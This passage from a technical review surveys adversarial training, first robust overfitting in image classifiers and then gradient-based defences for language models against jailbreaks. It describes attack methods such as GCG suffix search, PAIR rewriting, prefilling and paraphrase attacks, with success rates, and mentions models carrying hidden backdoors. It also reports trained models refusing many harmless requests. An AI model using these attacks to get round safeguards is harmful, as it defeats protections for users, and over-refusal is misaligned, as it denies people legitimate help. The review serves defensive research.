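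Memorisation then makes test images easier to attack. Suppose PGD adds faint dog features to a training image of a cat, enough to make the network classify it as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network learns to classify this image as a cat and so associates those dog features with cats. A test image of a dog already contains such features, so an attacker can more easily get it classified as a cat.

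Several experiments support this account. Robust overfitting appeared only in runs with a drop, and it began soon after the drop, whichever epoch Wang and colleagues chose. They also saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested them on checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards. These checkpoints classified most of the examples correctly in runs with a drop, but less than 25% in runs without one.

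The account also predicts that early mistakes on training images (cats taken for dogs) will lead to the reverse mistakes on test images later (dogs taken for cats). Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two kinds of mistakes grew after the learning rate dropped, and that there was almost none without a drop.

Larger drops in the learning rate led to more overfitting. Overfitting also increased with the perturbation budget up to about 10/255, then decreased, which fits the idea that a strong enough adversary prevents memorisation. Raising the budget after the learning rate drop also reduced overfitting, but raising it to 16/255 harmed robustness.

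Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of a copy with averaged weights. The table compares ReBAT with other remedies on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and testing robustness with AutoAttack. The figures for corrected labels come from Dong and colleagues, whose PGD baseline was almost the same.

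| Method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Averaged weights | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Corrected labels | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| AWP | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% |

Remedies based on three different theories remove nearly all of the decline, and their final results are within about two and a half points of each other. The success of any one remedy is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it. The predicted reversal of mistakes is better evidence for Wang and colleagues' theory, because the other two theories give no obvious reason to expect it.

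Robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw it begin before they lowered the rate, though their starting rate of 0.01 may already have been low enough for memorisation. Dong and colleagues also saw a large network overfit at a fixed learning rate. Its robust test error started falling again after about 1,000 epochs, which the idea of a broken balance doesn't explain.

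Lowering the learning rate also improves test robustness before it reduces it. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint had 53.3% robust accuracy when they lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.01, but only 50.7% when they lowered it to 0.05. Averaging the weights may provide some of the same benefit, since Wang and colleagues found that averaged weights did better with a small drop in the rate than with a large one.

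Overfitting on fixed perturbations is the hardest result for this account to explain. One could treat a fixed set of perturbations as the extreme case of an adversary too weak for the network, but "imbalance" would then mean little more than that the network can memorise its training set. The account's remaining distinctive claim, about misleading features, is close to the label-noise explanation, since in both the network learns the original label for an image that now partly resembles another class.

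### More data, synthetic images and compute

More training images reduce the need for these remedies. Wu and colleagues compared TRADES trained on the original CIFAR-10 images with a version that also used unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.1% without the extra images and 59.5% with them, even though the second network was slightly shallower. AWP added 3.1 points without the extra images and only 0.5 with them, as one would expect if extra data and AWP partly solve the same problem.

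Image generators can supply far more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test loss, which combined clean and attacked images, with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

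where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. $B$ and $E$ both depend on image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real ones. With good images, the best use of extra compute was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. With poor images, overfitting began sooner and extra data helped less.

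Their largest network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. With the same training compute as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6%, beating the older network's result. The older network had 267 million weights, which was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest network needed. An extrapolation that large is very uncertain.

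They also asked whether 100% robust accuracy is achievable. Three members of the team tried to identify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people could identify every image the network got right, human accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The study was small, but it suggests that attacks with a budget of 8/255 change the right answer for some images, which supports the idea of label noise. Early results suggested that attacks used in training can also produce such images.

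Later work shows little sign of progress beyond these results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90% and the limits of poor synthetic data. The 73.7% network, a WideResNet-94-16, still led the CIFAR-10 ranking in June 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

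### The adversary and the sample size

Poor search in the inner maximisation explains very little of robust overfitting. When test robustness peaked, the 18-layer network that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 resisted PGD on about 60% of training images and 53% of test images. By the end of training, it resisted PGD on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. The adversary was the same throughout, and the decline in test robustness also appears under AutoAttack.

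The inner problem matters more, because it determines how much the network has to fit. With a perturbation budget of zero, training is ordinary and the network hardly overfits. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds a mild decline in test robustness at 2/255 and a more severe one at larger budgets up to 8/255. The adversary's objective may also matter, since the networks that Robey and colleagues trained against BETA lost hardly any test robustness.

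A harder task leads to overfitting only when there are too few training examples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. On this evidence, most of the decline in test robustness is a generalisation problem that the inner maximisation makes worse.

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling runs fit this view. They used PGD-10 and a falling learning rate, conditions under which networks overfit smaller datasets, but these networks trained on almost every image only once and so had little chance to memorise it. With good synthetic images, test performance kept improving as the dataset grew. The runs also used TRADES, label smoothing and weight averaging, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

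## Gradient-based adversaries in the training of language models

The networks in the earlier sections mostly classified images, whose pixel values can change by small amounts. A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. The main attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adversarial training tries to make the model refuse these prompts, but a gradient step from one prompt doesn't produce another prompt.

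### Why the search is harder

A language model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token. Suppose one token has the embedding (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour has (0, 1). A gradient step might move the first embedding to (0.9, 0.2). The original token is still the closest, so rounding to the nearest token undoes the step. Changing the text requires moving all the way from one token's embedding to another's, and the gradient may not predict the change in loss well over that distance.

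There are also far too many combinations to try. If an attacker can append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

The objective changes as well, because a language model can give many harmful answers and many acceptable ones. Each training example therefore contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, usually a refusal. The adversary looks for the altered prompt, within some allowed set $S(x)$, that makes the harmful answer most likely:

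$$\max_{\hat x \in S(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)$$

The weight update then makes the safe answer to that prompt more likely and the harmful one less likely. A further loss on ordinary requests keeps the model useful. The adversary doesn't minimise the safe answer's likelihood, so its objective differs partly from that of the weight update, as in the non-zero-sum game of Robey and colleagues. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the safe-answer term.

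### Searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of jailbreaks and a training method called R2D2. R2D2's adversary is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose token replacements and then runs the model on the candidates to choose among them. A full GCG search takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights.

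Searching from scratch before every update would be far too slow, so R2D2 reuses adversarial prompts from earlier updates, an approach adapted from free adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts. Before each weight update, it picks eight at random and runs five more GCG steps on each against the current weights. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 111 GCG steps on average. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

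GCG succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model. Either few working suffixes remain, or GCG has become worse at finding them. PAIR's greater success doesn't show which is true, because PAIR and GCG search different sets of prompts.

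### Gradient ascent on embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the requirement that the adversary produce real text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i} \; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

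Here $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings. PGD can now search as it does with images. CAT takes ten steps and sets the radius as a fraction of the average embedding size, 5% for Mistral 7B.

Each CAT search needs 20 forward and backward passes, while R2D2's five GCG steps need 2,570. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted about 166 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 700. However, their count assumes that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 adversarial prompts each. The settings in *HarmBench* imply about 10 million passes for the searches, or 44 times CAT's total. The practical saving is smaller still, as *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of training a 7-billion-weight model at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. Efficiency remains the usual argument for working with embeddings, as in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026)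 and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, PAIR's success rate stayed at 40%. A variant called CAPO, which trains the model to prefer the safe answer to the harmful one, reduced that rate to zero. The same kind of training without an adversary barely changed GCG's success rate, so the perturbations caused the gain in robustness.

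It isn't obvious that training against embedding perturbations should protect a model from token-level attacks. A small ball around a token's embedding usually contains no other token, and adding a suffix makes the prompt longer. Unlike in image training, even an exact solution of the inner problem therefore guarantees nothing about the attacks that people use. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under the suffix attack GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points.

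### Gradient ascent on hidden activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial perturbations deeper in the network. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, because later layers represent more abstract features. PGD searches for perturbations at four layers together, each with its own Euclidean limit, and changes activations only at prompt positions.

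The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the model's answer for it.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| Refusal training, no adversary | 13.5% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| With embedding and latent adversaries | 6.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Training with the adversaries took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues added both adversaries at once on this model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the latent one contributed. On Llama 2 7B, the combination did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and used about a thirty-sixth of the processor time.

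### Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations

MixAT starts half of its searches from a paraphrase of the harmful request and half from the original, then runs PGD on the embeddings. Its inner problem therefore covers a ball around each paraphrase as well as one around the original. Its evaluation counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests and the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

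| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

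Training against one kind of attack left the model open to others. R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but only about a quarter of the paraphrases that worked on the original model, and training on paraphrases had the opposite weakness. MixAT was much better overall. It still worked on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where an attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 82.5% after CAT.

LAT did worse in these tests than in its original paper. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the published Llama 3 model, and on 67.5% against the version *MixAT* retrained from the public code.

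Adapting the adversary to the current weights mattered a great deal. When the adversarial examples came from the original model and stayed fixed during training, the share of requests that some attack broke rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The paper gives MixAT's result on Zephyr as 15% in one place and 12.5% in another.)

Small differences in the table mean little, because each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Results also vary widely between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds against R2D2 60% of the time in their table (40% in their text) and against CAT 10% of the time. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the published CAT model, which reverses the ranking.

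### Effects on ordinary use

Multiple-choice exams can miss most of the damage to a model's usefulness. On Qwen2.5 32B, MixAT lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 81.1% to 80.7%. But the model's conversation score fell from 85.4 to 70.3 out of 100, and it answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, down from 98.8%. It still answered 90% of a set of 40 simpler questions.

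Xhonneux and colleagues traced part of the problem to the test format. Researchers usually run MMLU without the markers that frame a chat. With the markers, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, and a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217. The R2D2 model also refused simple harmless commands but answered politer versions of them, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their style.

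Sheshadri and colleagues found smaller side effects on Llama 3 8B. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of their harmless requests. On XSTest, though, the published model answered only 63.6%.

### Theory for short suffixes and embeddings

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the suffixes used in training need to be. They studied a linear transformer, a simplified one-layer model that reads $N$ solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and can move each by a limited Euclidean distance. After training with $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples, the error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ is at most of order

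$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each example. To keep the last term constant, the training length needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length. Doubling the training suffix from 10 to 20 would offset a fourfold increase in the attack suffix, from 30 to 120.

The proof replaces the inner maximum with a closed-form upper bound because the exact problem was too hard to analyse. It therefore can't show whether a token search comes close to the worst suffix.

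Fu and colleagues trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion weights against GCG. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. On all five models, GCG's success rate correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. These results support training with short suffixes, but the correlation doesn't establish the square root, since $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ would probably correlate with the success rate too.

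Longer training suffixes didn't help against every attack. On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% with 50-token suffixes.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the analysis to perturbed embeddings. Their upper bound on the error under a suffix attack falls as the training radius grows. This offers a reason why continuous adversarial training helps against attacks made of real text, but the bound is for a linear model and does not measure a language model's robustness.

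The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A large singular value turns a small change in the input into a large change in the embedding, which may exceed the training radius. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They report that their method balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT does on six language models under six attacks.

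### Which findings from image models carry over

None of these papers repeats the restart experiments that found similar losses at many separate maxima in image models, so they don't show whether one search per prompt is nearly as good as many. Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that embedding attacks without a distance limit drove the loss to zero on all their models. This rules out the crudest kind of gradient masking, but it doesn't show how close ten steps come to the maximum inside the ball.

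There is one small test of single-step adversarial training, the setting that causes catastrophic overfitting in image models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained the 2-billion-weight Gemma with one full-size embedding step instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%. With ten-step training it fell to 17.5%, and exam scores dropped slightly less. The researchers tested the one-step model only with GCG, so the result doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting, which would take multi-step PGD on the embeddings to detect. The papers also don't report whether robustness to new prompts declines late in training.

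Transfer between attacks is much better documented, and it is less reliable than in image models. Strong attacks on image models usually search the same box as the training adversary, and switching from cross-entropy PGD to a stronger combination typically lowers robust accuracy by a few points. In the Zephyr tests, the most successful single attack on the CAT model succeeded on 55% of requests, while at least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 67.5%. R2D2 would have looked perfectly robust if it had been tested only with GCG. Solving the inner problem better can't fix this if the allowed set leaves out the attacks that people use.

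Newer methods are meant to widen that set. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes distributional adversarial training, which samples new harmful prompts and then searches for perturbations around them.

Perturbing activations can also help against a threat that is absent from the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models with hidden backdoors, without training on the triggers. On one model, a score for safe answers when the trigger was present rose from −10.1 to −4.3 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 with LAT added.

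Learning to open with a refusal is a narrower kind of robustness. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out that a model that always opens this way looks safe in ordinary tests, even if it can't recover once it has begun a harmful answer. The prefilling attack partly tests the ability to recover, and it still succeeded 6.8% of the time on Llama 3 after the model was trained with both adversaries.
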